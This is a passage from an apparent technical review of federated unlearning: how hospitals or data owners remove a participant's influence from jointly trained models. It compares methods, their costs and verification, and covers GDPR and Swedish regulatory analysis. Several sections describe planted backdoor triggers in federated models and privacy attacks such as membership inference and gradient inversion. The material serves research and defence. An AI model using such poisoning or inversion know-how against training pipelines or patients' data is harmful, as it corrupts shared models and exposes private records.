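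Qiao and colleagues designed PDUDT, an earlier method with a proof, to remove whole participants. It estimates the departing participant's influence from stored gradients, adds noise and then continues training, for 200 rounds in the experiments. The storage it needs grows with the number of rounds and neighbors. In the ring of ten hospitals, storing 100 rounds would take about 9 GB per hospital.

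The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a Bayesian method by Gong and colleagues that avoids this spread of influence by keeping a separate term in the model for each participant. A departing participant deletes its own term and passes the model on.

### When the server sees only sums

FedEraser's archive and the running sums used to subtract a participant's contribution both depend on individual updates, which the server never sees under secure aggregation. Mora and colleagues object to keeping such histories even without secure aggregation, because it violates a basic rule of federated learning that the server should keep updates only until it has averaged them.

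A hospital could keep a running sum of its own updates, which takes 44.8 MB, and give it to the server to subtract when the hospital leaves. The sum would reveal the hospital's total change over 100 rounds. That is less than 100 separate updates would reveal, but secure aggregation was supposed to hide it too.

Reversal and FedQUIT need no stored updates, but they run into the same conflict at the end. The departing hospital returns its model in a round of its own, so the sum contains only that hospital's message and cannot hide it. The server would get an update computed only from the hospital's private data, which would be vulnerable to membership tests and gradient inversion. The hospital could instead send its correction in an ordinary round, masked together with the other nine updates. That would dilute the correction tenfold unless the hospital scaled it up, and the result would need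 testing.

Retraining, returning to an earlier model and FATS all work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the common models and a list of who took part. Ten hospitals that rely on secure aggregation and want an exact result must therefore retrain in full or, if the participant being removed joined late, in part.

### Several withdrawals

If three of the ten hospitals leave one after another and the group retrains each time, it needs 900, 800 and 700 client-rounds, or 2,400 in all. If the group can wait and handle the three requests together, it retrains once and needs only 700.

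With FedQUIT, several participants can leave in one special round. Each trains a copy of the shared model to forget its own data, and the server averages the copies. Every copy still contains the other departing participants' influence, so the average could bring some of it back. When two of ten participants left together in a test with uneven CIFAR-100 data, the final model was 32.7 percent accurate on their data, compared with 30.1 percent for retraining and 63.1 percent before the removal. It took 2.3 GB of traffic, compared with 144 GB for retraining. Removing participants one at a time avoids the problem but uses more resources.

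Several participants can also influence a model jointly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues had four attackers each plant one part of a combined trigger in a digit classifier. Removing one attacker disabled that attacker's part, but the combined trigger kept working until a second attacker was removed.

Repeated withdrawals are harder for methods that rely on a recorded history, because each removal makes the record out of date. After a subtraction and a distillation, the model is no longer the sum of the recorded updates, so subtracting a second participant's updates is even less justified than the first subtraction. A server using FedEraser would have to replace its archive with the recalibrated updates after every removal. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* describes SIFU, a method designed for repeated removals, which comes with a proof and adds no work for the participants during training.

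Proven guarantees weaken as requests add up. Under FATS, the chance of retraining is at most $\rho$ times the number of withdrawals, so with 100,000 phones and $\rho = 0.1$, this bound reaches one half after five withdrawals. The certified method for decentralized networks limits the total number of records participants can delete before accuracy suffers too much. Wu, Tao and colleagues tested three consecutive requests, which together removed 20 percent of each participant's data, and accuracy recovered after each one.

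## Removing a participant whose outputs or distilled model were shared

When ten hospitals share predictions instead of weights, they have no common network to correct after one of them leaves. The difficulty of removing that hospital's contribution depends on what the other nine did with its predictions. If they trained their own models on them, the contribution is merged, because nobody can divide the resulting weights by origin. The contribution is separable if they kept it in something they can delete, such as a file of logits or a separate small model.

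### Repeated distillation merges contributions

Under FedMD, every hospital trains its own model toward the group's average outputs in each round. Suppose private training alone brings one logit on one public image to 0 at hospital A, 3 at B and 9 at C. In each round, the server averages the three logits, each hospital moves its logit halfway to the average, and private training then moves it halfway back to its original value of 0, 3 or 9.

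| Round | A sends | B sends | C sends | Average | Average after deleting C's logits | Average if C had never joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 7.75 | 4 | 2.13 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.31 | 7.44 | 4 | 2.28 | 1.5 |

Deleting C's logits from the server's records corrects only the first round. From the second round on, A and B send logits that C has already raised, and their private models carry the same influence. In this example, C's influence would halve with each round of training without C. It may last much longer in a large network, since the backdoors survived continued training under federated averaging.

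Ten hospitals that each send 200 kB of logits in each of 100 rounds produce a 200 MB history, compared with 45 GB for weight updates. But this history is not enough to restore the hospitals' models. To remove one hospital exactly, each of the other nine has to return to the model it had before the first exchange, which no other hospital had influenced, and repeat all 100 rounds. That takes 900 client-rounds, as many as under federated averaging, plus the training on public images. Only the traffic is lower, at 360 MB instead of about 81 GB.

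If the departing hospital joined in round 61, the other nine can resume from their models from round 60, provided each kept a copy. The server cannot restore those models for them, because it never had their weights.

### Knowledge that returns after a correction

Few methods address removal under repeated distillation. *A knowledge distillation based heterogeneous federated forgetting learning algorithm* (Wang, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proposes one for groups with differing models. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies how removed knowledge comes back. In its system, a server trains a large language model (the teacher) together with 50 devices that hold smaller ones (the students). Each round, the students learn from the teacher's answers to public prompts, and the teacher learns from theirs. If the server removes knowledge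 only from the teacher, the teacher relearns it from the students.

To predict this, Ding and colleagues give each model $j$ a residual $r_j$, the fraction of the removed data's effect that it still carries. The residuals change from round to round as

$$r_{t+1} = W r_t$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the fraction of model $j$'s residual that model $i$ takes over. Averaging weights only spreads a residual around. Distillation copies it, because the sender keeps what it passes on. If the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is below 1, the residuals die out. Otherwise their sum over all later rounds is infinite unless the server corrects every affected model.

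Suppose one teacher and nine students all carry the removed participant's full effect. In each round, every receiver adds 2 percent of the sender's residual to its own, and further training then erases 10 percent of the result. Summed over all later rounds and models, each student's residual contributes about 17 to the total exposure, and the teacher's contributes about 37. Correcting only the teacher therefore removes about 37 of the total 187. If receivers added 5 percent instead of 2, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.9 × (1 + 0.05 × √9) = 1.035, and the removed knowledge would never fade.

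HERD estimates these exposures from a log of who sent what to whom. It corrects the models that would contribute most until the estimated remainder falls below a chosen limit. The server corrects a student by having it learn from the corrected teacher's answers. It also blocks later messages that contain the removed content. When an offline device returns, the server corrects it if its remaining influence is too large.

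The table shows what happened after one of the 50 devices asked for removal. An exposure of 1 is equivalent to one model carrying the full effect for one round. Relapse is the largest later rise, in percentage points, in the match between the teacher's answers and the removed ones.

| Method | Models corrected | Exposure | Relapse | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the teacher only | 1 | 172 | 4.7 | 20 s |
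| Newton correction (Wu, Tao and colleagues) of every affected model | 35 | 18 | 0.3 | 230 s |
| Add noise to every affected model and distill again | 35 | 16 | 0.0 | 1,372 s |
| HERD | 16 | 13 | 0.5 | 83 s |
| Retraining | – | 0 | 0.1 | 4,035 s |

HERD took about 2 percent as long as retraining and left less exposure than correcting every affected model, presumably because it also blocks later messages. The result is approximate. The proof concerns the equation for the residuals, which assumes that every model forgets a fixed share in each round. The backdoors that survived further clean training suggest that this share can be very small.

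HERD also fits the ten hospitals poorly. A hospital that asks to be removed has to send its data to the server, which needs them to correct the teacher and to recognize messages that contain them. A hospital that joined to keep its images at home would be unlikely to send them. Blocking works for identifiable facts, such as the details of the invented authors in these tests, but a hospital's influence is spread over all the image logits. FedMD has no central teacher to correct first. The hospitals would still have to rerun the training to get an exact result.

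### One round of distillation

Now suppose the hospitals exchange logits only once. Each trains a model alone and sends its 50,000 logits to the server, which trains one student model on the averages. The server keeps the ten sets separately, which takes 2 MB. When a hospital leaves, the server deletes its set, averages the other nine and trains a new student.

In the example, A, B and C send 0, 3 and 9. Without C, the average is 1.5, exactly what A and B would have produced by themselves. None of the nine hospitals has to train anything. The removal is exact if the following conditions hold:

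- Each hospital trained its model without input from the others. If they started from common weights, these came from outside the group.
- The server trains the new student from a fresh start instead of continuing with the old one.
- The server recomputes whatever depended on all ten sets, such as the weight it gives each hospital or the predictions it discards as outliers. It also does not reuse training settings that it tuned with the departed hospital's logits.
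- No remaining hospital has trained its own model on the old student's predictions.

The last condition is the easiest to break, because the hospitals return to repeated distillation as soon as they use the student to improve their own models and send new logits.

If the server stores each hospital's logits separately, it can run attacks on individual hospitals that secure aggregation would prevent. The hospitals can avoid this by saving their own logits. When one leaves, the remaining nine rerun the secure sum, sending 200 kB each, and the server never sees any single hospital's logits.

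If a hospital stays in the federation but has to delete one patient's images, it retrains its own model without them and sends the server new logits. Only that hospital and the server have to do any work.

The disadvantage is lower accuracy, because the hospitals learn from each other only once. In the house-number tests by Wan and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

The server can also limit how much of the student it has to retrain. Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, point out that a student that learned from all teachers together must be fully retrained whenever one teacher changes. Their method, PURGE, instead trains $N$ students on separate groups of teachers and separate parts of the distillation data, so a change in one teacher affects only one student. It then averages the students' predictions.

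If several teachers share a student, it learns first from one of them, then from the first two, and so on, and the system saves the student at each stage. With $c$ teachers per student and $r$ saved steps for each teacher added, retraining is faster by a factor of

$$N \cdot \frac{6c^2r + 6c}{4c^2r + 3cr + 3c - r + 3}$$

This is 10 with ten teachers and ten students, and 5 × 36/30 = 6 with ten teachers, five students and $r = 1$. When one student learned from 32 teachers one at a time, it lost 7.35 points of accuracy on house numbers, compared with 0.18 when the teachers were added gradually.

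With 32 teachers and 32 students, Quan and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 32 times on handwritten digits. Accuracy was 97.16 percent, compared with 97.08 percent for students that each learned from all the teachers. On CIFAR-100, both kinds of student reached 26 to 27 percent, but even the teachers reached only 30.5 percent. Splitting data this finely greatly reduces accuracy on hard tasks. In the hospital example, ten students would each learn from 500 public images.

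### Seed models that stay separate

If a student learned from only one hospital, the group could delete that student when the hospital leaves. HDUS, the system without a server in which participants send distilled seed models to their neighbors, works this way. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Heterogeneous Decentralized Machine Unlearning with Seed Model Distillation* that the examples used for distillation can be simulated and can differ between participants. Each participant stores the seed models it receives and classifies a new input by combining their predictions with those of its main model, which it trained on its private data.

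If participant $i$ has a main model $f_i$ and seed models $s_1, \dots, s_K$ from $K$ neighbors, its prediction for input $x$ is

$$F_i(x) = (1-\lambda)\, f_i(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the neighbors count. When neighbor $j$ leaves, the participant deletes $s_j$ and uses

$$F_i'(x) = (1-\lambda)\, f_i(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq j} s_k(x)$$

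Suppose a hospital has nine neighbors and $\lambda = 0.5$. Its main model has a weight of 0.5, and each seed model has a weight of 0.5/9, or about 0.056. When one neighbor leaves, no model needs retraining. The main model keeps its weight of 0.5, and the weight of each remaining seed model rises to 0.5/8, or 0.0625. If the main model gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.6, the eight remaining seed models each give 0.8, and the departing one gives 0.35, the combined prediction is 0.675 before the departure and 0.7 afterward.

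Ye and colleagues tested HDUS with five participants on CIFAR-10 and six on simpler images. Each participant held data from nine of the ten classes and exchanged models with all the others. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the "equal" columns, all participants had the same large network. In the "mixed" columns, one had a small network, two had medium ones and two had large ones.

| Method | ResNet, equal | ResNet, mixed | MobileNet, equal | MobileNet, mixed |
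|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 70.3% | 65.6% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate private models, combined predictions | 74.1% | 51.9% | 74.9% | 52.2% |
| Federated averaging | 78.3% | 62.0% | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| Averaging with neighbors | 72.4% | 50.4% | 73.3% | 51.4% |
| HDUS | 74.8% | 68.1% | 75.3% | 71.5% |

HDUS was 3.5 to 4 points behind federated averaging when all participants used the same network architecture. It led when the networks were mixed, but largely because Ye and colleagues gave every participant the smallest network in the three methods that share private weights, while HDUS and training alone kept the mixture. This comparison is fair if one weak device has to take part. The ten hospitals can all run ResNet-18, so the equal-network columns are the relevant ones for them.

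Among methods that used the mixture, HDUS beat training alone by 2.5 points with ResNet and 5.1 with MobileNet. On the simpler images, the methods were within about 4 points of each other. Ye and colleagues state that mixed networks reduced HDUS's accuracy by 1.25 percent on average, but the reduction in their own results is about 2.4 points.

Removal took less than a minute, and the remaining participants could make predictions throughout. The methods that average weights needed much longer to recover.

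### What HDUS guarantees

Wu, Tao and colleagues object that HDUS has no formal removal guarantee. But when a participant leaves entirely, deleting its seed model is an exact removal. No other participant's main model or seed model learned from the departed participant's seed model, so each remaining participant has the same models it would have had without that neighbor.

The argument fails if a seed model influences any other model. A hospital might label its unlabeled scans with the combined predictions and train on those labels, or distill the combination into one faster network. Either step merges the neighbors' contributions in a single model. The choice of $\lambda$ can also depend on the departed neighbor, if the hospital tuned it while that neighbor's seed model was part of the combination. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance avoids this.

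If a hospital deletes one patient's images but stays in the network, it has to retrain its main model, distill a new seed model, and send that seed model to all nine neighbors. The transfers take 18 MB in total if the seed model has half a million parameters.

The privacy claim has weaker support than the removal claim. Ye and colleagues argue that neighbors cannot deduce private data because a seed model never trains on it, but they did not test this by attacking any seed models. Other researchers have found in tests that student models reveal some of what their teachers memorized. Deleting a seed model does not undo such a leak, since a neighbor could have studied or copied the model before deleting it.

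HDUS also limits knowledge sharing to direct neighbors, because each participant sends only a seed model distilled from its own main model and does not pass on what it received. In a ring of ten hospitals, hospital 1 would learn from hospitals 2 and 10 but not from the other seven. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but it does not show in their results because they connected every participant to every other.

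Each participant stores and runs one seed model per neighbor, so storage and computation grow with the number of neighbors. Nine seed models of half a million parameters each take 18 MB and add 4.5 million parameters to the main model's 11.2 million for each prediction. With 1,000 neighbors, the seed models would take 2 GB and have about 45 times as many parameters as the main model.

### Weights can stay separate too

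Contributions can be kept apart without distillation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, which does this with ordinary models. It splits the training data into shards and trains one model on each independently. The models then vote on each prediction. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, only the model whose shard contains it needs retraining.

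SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last saved model that was not trained on the record. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, retraining for one removal request is up to $(R+1)S/2$ times faster than retraining everything, or up to 510 times faster with 20 shards and 50 slices.

The gains are much smaller when several requests hit different shards. With the same 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues found the following:

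| Task | Requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| House numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points (correct class among top five guesses) |

Accuracy falls on complex tasks because each model is trained on few examples of each class. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced this loss to about 2 points.

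Ten hospitals could each act as one shard. Each would train a ResNet-18 alone and send its weights once to the others, and the group would combine the ten networks' predictions by vote. To remove a hospital, the others would delete its network. To remove one patient, that patient's hospital would retrain from a saved model, and keeping 50 saved models would take 2.2 GB on its own disk. However, every hospital would have to store and run ten networks, and would hold the full weights of models trained on the others' private images, which are the kind of message most exposed to privacy attacks.

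Bourtoule and colleagues add that the voting step should not learn from the training data, because otherwise it may need retraining after a deletion. They tried a trained controller that decides how much each model counts, but it improved accuracy too little to justify the possible retraining.

The same issue arises in a much larger system. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, a different team from the one that attacked output-sharing, built a language model from parts that separate data owners train. They work mainly at Ai2, a research institute in Seattle. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several interchangeable modules. The model comes together as follows:

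1. Ai2 trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text and gives it to every data owner.
2. Each owner copies the model's feedforward layers and trains the copy, its expert, on its own text. The rest of the model stays frozen.
3. Each owner also trains one row of the router's matrix, a vector that determines which tokens go to its expert.
4. Ai2 puts the experts side by side and stacks the rows into one router.

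To remove an owner, the operator deletes its expert and its row. Training each expert alongside the frozen public model makes the parts compatible. In a test with four datasets, the average score over 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the experts were trained without the public model.

The full model combines public text with seven collections that stand in for private data, such as news, code and Reddit posts. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues compared the average scores on 31 tasks:

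| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 |
| Separately trained models, combined predictions | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, without further router training | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, with further router training | 52.4 |

Removing FlexOlmo's news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles and barely affected the other tasks. In the test with four datasets, FlexOlmo, whose experts are trained separately, scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a mixture of experts trained on all the data together, though the latter used twice as much computation for training. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much as a single model, and the version with eight has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them at a time.

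The optional router training weakens the removal guarantee. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, using a classifier it trained on both, and Ai2 then adjusts all the router rows together on these documents. So after an expert is removed, the remaining rows still reflect that expert and the documents its owner chose. To remove the expert exactly, Ai2 would have to repeat this training without the expert and those documents, on up to 5 billion tokens, or skip it from the start and accept an average score about one point lower.

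The experts also train directly on private text, so their weights can reveal it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the math collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. They found a near match for 0.7 percent of the documents with the math expert included, 1.6 percent with a model that continued training on the math data alone, and 0.1 percent with the public model, which had not seen the documents. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy.

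### Whether the saving comes from sharing outputs

The designs differ in what participants share and whether their contributions stay separate. The table shows what the remaining participants must do to remove exactly one hospital that took part from the start.

| Design | What participants share | Contributions | Work after one of ten hospitals leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Weights | Merged | 900 client-rounds |
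| FedMD | Outputs | Merged | 900 client-rounds |
| One-round distillation | Outputs | Separable until the server trains the student | Retrain one student |
| HDUS | Distilled models | Separable | Delete one seed model at each neighbor |
| SISA with one shard per hospital | Weights | Separable | Delete one network |
| FlexOlmo without router training | Weights of one module | Separable | Delete one module |

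Keeping models separate reduces the training needed to remove a participant. Whether participants share outputs or weights does not determine this, since removal requires extensive retraining under FedMD, which shares outputs, but not under SISA, even with shared weights. Tests by Ye and colleagues give direct evidence. One of their comparison methods combined the predictions of full private models instead of seed models, and removing a participant from it also took less than a minute. Its accuracy with equal ResNets was 74.1 percent, against 74.8 for HDUS, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

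Keeping models separate limits how much participants can learn from each other. In the same test, training alone reached 70.3 percent, so HDUS achieved a little over half of the 8-point gain from federated averaging. A group can distill its separate models into one to recover some of the speed it loses at prediction time. The new model merges their contributions, but if the group keeps the separate models and nobody trains them on the merged model's outputs, removing a participant requires only one new round of distillation.

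## Checking that a removal worked and meets the law

A hospital that leaves the group cannot tell from the new model whether the others have removed its contribution. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that participants have no reliable way to verify a removal, and that current metrics and simple notifications give too little assurance.

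### The usual tests and what they miss

**Comparison with a retrained model.** The standard benchmark is a model trained again without the departed participant. Wu, Liang and colleagues, in *Zero-shot Federated Unlearning via Transforming from Data-Dependent to Personalized Model-Centric*, write the goal as

$$\Phi[FL(D \setminus D_f)] = \Phi[FU(FL(D), D, D_f)]$$

$D$ is all the data, $D_f$ is the departed participant's share, $FL$ is training, $FU$ is removal and $\Phi$ is the probability distribution of the outputs. Two models can satisfy this equation and still have different weights, which matters if other hospitals can inspect the weights.

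Training involves randomness, so even two retrained models differ. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), a thesis on federated search systems, notes that this makes it hard to tell a model before removal from one after it. After removal with FedQUIT, for example, the model was 59.4 percent accurate on the departed participant's data, compared with 58.0 percent for the retrained model. This gap would suggest that some influence remained if five retrained models all fell within 0.2 points of 58 percent, but not if they ranged from 57 to 60 percent.

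Testers therefore need several retrained models. Training each one takes the ten hospitals 900 client-rounds, the work that approximate removal is supposed to avoid. The hospitals could instead validate a method once, on a trial withdrawal, before they rely on it.

Membership tests measure whether an attacker can still recognize the departed hospital's records. The target is the result for a model retrained without those records, which need not be 50 percent. In the FedQUIT tests, it was 55.6 percent.

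An attack's average accuracy can hide a few patients who are still exposed after a removal. Suppose 30 of a hospital's 3,000 images remain fully recognizable and the attacker can only guess about the rest. The attack is then correct for about 50.5 percent of the images, which is so close to chance that the removal appears to have worked. But at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, the attack finds about 33 of the images, while guessing would find 3.

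A removal can also go too far, as FedQUIT's forgetting step did on Shakespeare's text, so testers should check for scores that are too low as well as too high.

A model can retain removed data even when membership attacks detect little of it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, membership attacks on distilled language models identified few of the teacher models' training records, yet the distilled models still reproduced some memorized samples word for word. The experiments tested distillation rather than removal, but some removal methods use distillation to repair the model.

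The test also needs the departed participant's records. Wu, Liang and colleagues point out that people who withdraw often revoke access to their data immediately, and that privacy rules may require hospitals to delete medical records after training. In either case, nobody may be able to run the test.

To test a removal with a **planted backdoor**, the departing participant, or a researcher playing that role, plants a trigger during training and checks whether it still works after the removal. The trigger's success rate should match its rate on a model retrained without that participant. That rate may not be zero. In tests by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, the trigger still appeared to work on 8.9 percent of film reviews after retraining without the attacker, presumably because any model gets some reviews wrong.

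A ruined model also passes this test. When the researchers subtracted the attacker's updates from a road sign classifier, the backdoor's success rate fell from 96 percent to 0, but the model's accuracy fell from 99.7 to 11.2 percent. A method can also erase a backdoor and leave the influence of ordinary scans in place, because a backdoor is an artificial pattern and much more distinct. And a hospital that plants a backdoor to check on the others corrupts the model they all use.

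**Accuracy on the remaining data** shows whether the removal damaged the model, but not whether the model forgot the participant's data, because the original model would pass the same test. Unusually high accuracy may even be a sign that the removal failed. If a hospital that supplied most of the images of a rare disease is removed, the model should get worse at recognizing that disease. If it does not, the hospital's influence probably remains.

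All four tests can also be run too early, because a corrected model may relearn the removed knowledge from other participants' models, as happened in experiments by Ding and colleagues. A group that continues training should repeat the tests on every participant's model after several rounds.

### What the difference between two models reveals

Removing a participant's data can expose that data to anyone who has both the old and the new model. Suppose A, B and C train a single weight until it settles at 4, the average of their targets 0, 3 and 9. C leaves, and the other two retrain the weight to 1.5. Because the removal was exact, an observer who has seen both values can compute 3 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 9, which is C's target.

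Such a clean subtraction is rarely possible with large networks, especially if the group retrains from new random weights. But some removal methods produce a correction close to a gradient. In the certified method for decentralized networks, a participant sends the others a correction computed from the gradients of the records it deletes, plus noise. Without the noise, a recipient who knew the number of remaining records and could estimate the curvature of the loss could approximately calculate the sum of those gradients. If a single patient had asked for deletion, the sum would be the gradient of that patient's record, which is the easiest case for gradient inversion.

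Removal also makes membership tests easier. If the model's scaled confidence score for a scan falls from 4.2 to 2.2 after a removal, while the scores for other scans change by at most 0.4, the scan was probably among the removed data. The attacker does not need to train reference models, because the new model serves as one.

The fewer records a group removes, the more the difference between the old and new models reveals about each one. When a hospital withdraws 3,000 images, their effects on the model are mixed together. But a patient who asks for deletion may be the only person whose data accounts for the difference, so a request meant to protect privacy can reduce it. Handling several requests at once or training with differential privacy would help. Restricting access to old versions is harder, because under federated averaging every participant receives the common model in every round.

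Separable contributions change who can learn something. In HDUS, the neighbors already hold the departed hospital's seed model and could always run it, so deleting it tells them nothing new. An outsider who sees only a hospital's combined predictions does learn something. If $F$ is the prediction with all $K$ seed models, $F'$ the prediction without the departed model $s_j$, and $\bar{s}$ the average of the remaining seed models, then

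$$F - F' = \frac{\lambda}{K}\,(s_j - \bar{s})$$

With nine neighbors and $\lambda = 0.5$, a prediction that rises from 0.675 to 0.7 when a seed model departs shows that the model gave a probability 0.45 below the average of the other eight. Before the departure, an outsider could not separate that model's prediction from the rest.

One-round distillation has a worse version of this problem, and secure aggregation does not solve it. Suppose the server learns only the sum of the hospitals' logits, which is 12 for A, B and C. When C leaves, A and B rerun the secure sum and the server gets 3. Subtracting gives 9, which is C's logit. For the ten hospitals, the same subtraction would reveal all 50,000 logits of the one that left. To prevent this, they would have to add noise to the new sum or rely on the server having deleted the old one.

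### Copies that the recipients keep

Removing a hospital from the current model does not delete what it has already sent to others. The table shows what they could still hold if they saved everything they received.

| What the hospital shared | Who can hold it | What they can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, under plain federated averaging | The server, 4.48 GB over 100 rounds | Run and attack 100 versions of the hospital's model |
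| Logits on public images | The server, 20 MB over 100 rounds | Train a copy of the hospital's model, estimate its class shares |
| A seed model | Every neighbor, 2 MB each | Run and attack the small model |
| A full network, for voting | Every other hospital, 44.8 MB each | Run and attack the private model |

The other nine hospitals may also have saved the common models or averaged logits of earlier rounds, which carry the departed hospital's influence.

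Testing the current model cannot detect a file on someone else's disk, and a cryptographic proof cannot show that a recipient who could read the file kept no copy. The departing hospital has to rely on the recipients to delete their copies and on evidence such as deletion logs, signed confirmations and audits. Separable designs depend most heavily on this cooperation and evidence, since a neighbor can quickly delete a seed model but can also quickly copy it first.

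A stronger solution is never to give recipients a readable copy. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), a Swedish government inquiry's report on privacy-enhancing technology, describes trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that outside parties can check cryptographically for tampering. Hospitals could keep each other's seed models encrypted and run them only in such an environment, with software that deletes a model on request. The inquiry cautions that harmful code introduced from inside can still do damage, and that memory can be limited. Nine seed models take only 18 MB, so memory should not be an obstacle here.

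### Proposals for proving a removal

Some proposals let the departing participant inspect the model. *EFU* (2025) describes VeriFi, which measures how far the shared model and its predictions have shifted since the removal request. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) uses fingerprints that let participants check a removal themselves, and reports removals two to three times faster than retraining. Inspecting a model has the same weakness as a backdoor test, because a server that discovered the fingerprint might remove only the fingerprint.

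Other proposed methods prove that the server did the agreed calculation. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) presents VerFU, which uses a hash that preserves addition. In a toy version, the hash of $x$ is $2^x$ modulo 101. Two remaining devices contribute 3 and 5, and the server has to subtract the departing device's past contribution, 2. The hashes of the three numbers are 8, 32 and 4. The correct result is 6, and its hash, 64, equals 8 × 32 / 4. If the server returned 7, the hash would be 27 instead of 64, and the departing device would notice.

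In VerFU, the devices also commit to their hashes in advance, so nobody can change a hash later to fit a forged result. The paper proves that a server has only a negligible chance of passing off a forged result, provided that the discrete logarithm, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard to solve. This guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the model has forgotten the participant. Correctly subtracting a participant's updates can still leave a model far from the retrained one, as the one-weight example in the section on merged weights showed.

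*EFU* aims to enforce the removal instead of checking it afterwards. It argues that existing methods rely on the server to include the update that removes a participant's influence, and that they reveal to the server that the participant is leaving. With EFU, participants encrypt their updates, so the server cannot tell an update meant for removal from an ordinary one. EFU works with any method in which the departing participant computes the removal itself, and it removes the participant's influence only as well as that method does.

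*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* describes Starfish, a system that comes closer to a full guarantee. Two servers hold the update history in secret shares and compute the removal together, so neither sees a participant's raw updates. Participants have to trust the servers not to combine their shares. A theoretical bound limits how far the resulting model can be from a retrained one.

### A person's right to erasure and an organization's right to leave

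Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, gives individuals a right to erasure. An organization must erase a person's data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs them, the person withdraws the consent it relied on, or it processed them unlawfully. It normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. Under Article 19, it must also tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A hospital that shared messages containing personal data would therefore have to notify the server's operator and the other hospitals.

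The right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest, or where erasure would seriously impair scientific research. Hospitals often rely on these grounds instead of consent, so a patient may have no right to be removed from a model even if the hospital could easily remove them.

A hospital has no right to erasure under Article 17, which protects people. Its right to leave the group, and any right to have its contribution removed, comes from the contract among the hospitals. That contract can require more than the law does, such as exact retraining or the deletion of every stored update. It can require less, but it cannot take away a patient's rights. If the messages contain personal data, the remaining hospitals need a legal basis to keep them, regardless of the contract.

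The two kinds of request therefore require different evidence. A patient's request covers one person's data and all copies of it, wherever they are. A hospital's request might concern its influence on the model, even if nobody could extract any of its records from the model. The contract should state how the group will measure that influence, because the GDPR sets no standard for it.

### When a model counts as personal data

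Article 17 applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly or obtaining it through queries is insignificant, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case.

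Researchers judge removal by comparing the model with one that never saw the departed participant's data, whereas the Opinion's standard for anonymity is whether anyone could realistically get personal data out of the model. A model could therefore count as anonymous without any removal, or closely match its retrained version and still not be anonymous because it reveals data about the remaining patients.

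The Swedish inquiry reads the Opinion as requiring organizations to show that their models are anonymous and to consider testing them against attempts at re-identification. But it notes that no general guidelines exist for such tests, so organizations are unsure whether they have done enough. In one test it describes, a reasonably competent person without specialist knowledge tries to identify people using publicly available sources. This test would be too lenient for the ten hospitals, because their most likely attackers are each other, and they have technical staff, their own patient records and every version of the common model.

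In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish regulator recognize that keeping raw data local supports data minimization. But they warn against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous, and recommend a technical and legal analysis of each case.

### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

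The Swedish regulator, IMY, had already analyzed such a case. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital planned to predict which heart-failure patients would return to the hospital within 30 days by training on variables such as sex, age and length of stay and combining their weights on a central server. IMY advised them in autumn 2022 and published its conclusions in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023). The hospitals used no real patient data in the project.

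IMY found that each hospital appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, as part of its duty to improve the quality of care. However, it considered that the hospitals would be disclosing personal data to each other by exchanging weights, because the local weights might "remember" patient data and either hospital might be able to extract information about the other's patients from the combined model. Patient data are generally secret under Swedish law, and IMY did not assess whether any exception would permit the disclosure. It stressed that its conclusion might not hold for other forms of federated learning.

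IMY based this on two possible attacks rather than on a demonstration. One was membership inference, a well-documented risk. The other was model inversion, in which the attacker adjusts an invented patient's values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY treats such a prediction as a sign that the patient was in the training data. That is weak evidence, because a very sick patient who was not in the training data could get the same prediction. The hospitals estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks of work, and might still fail.

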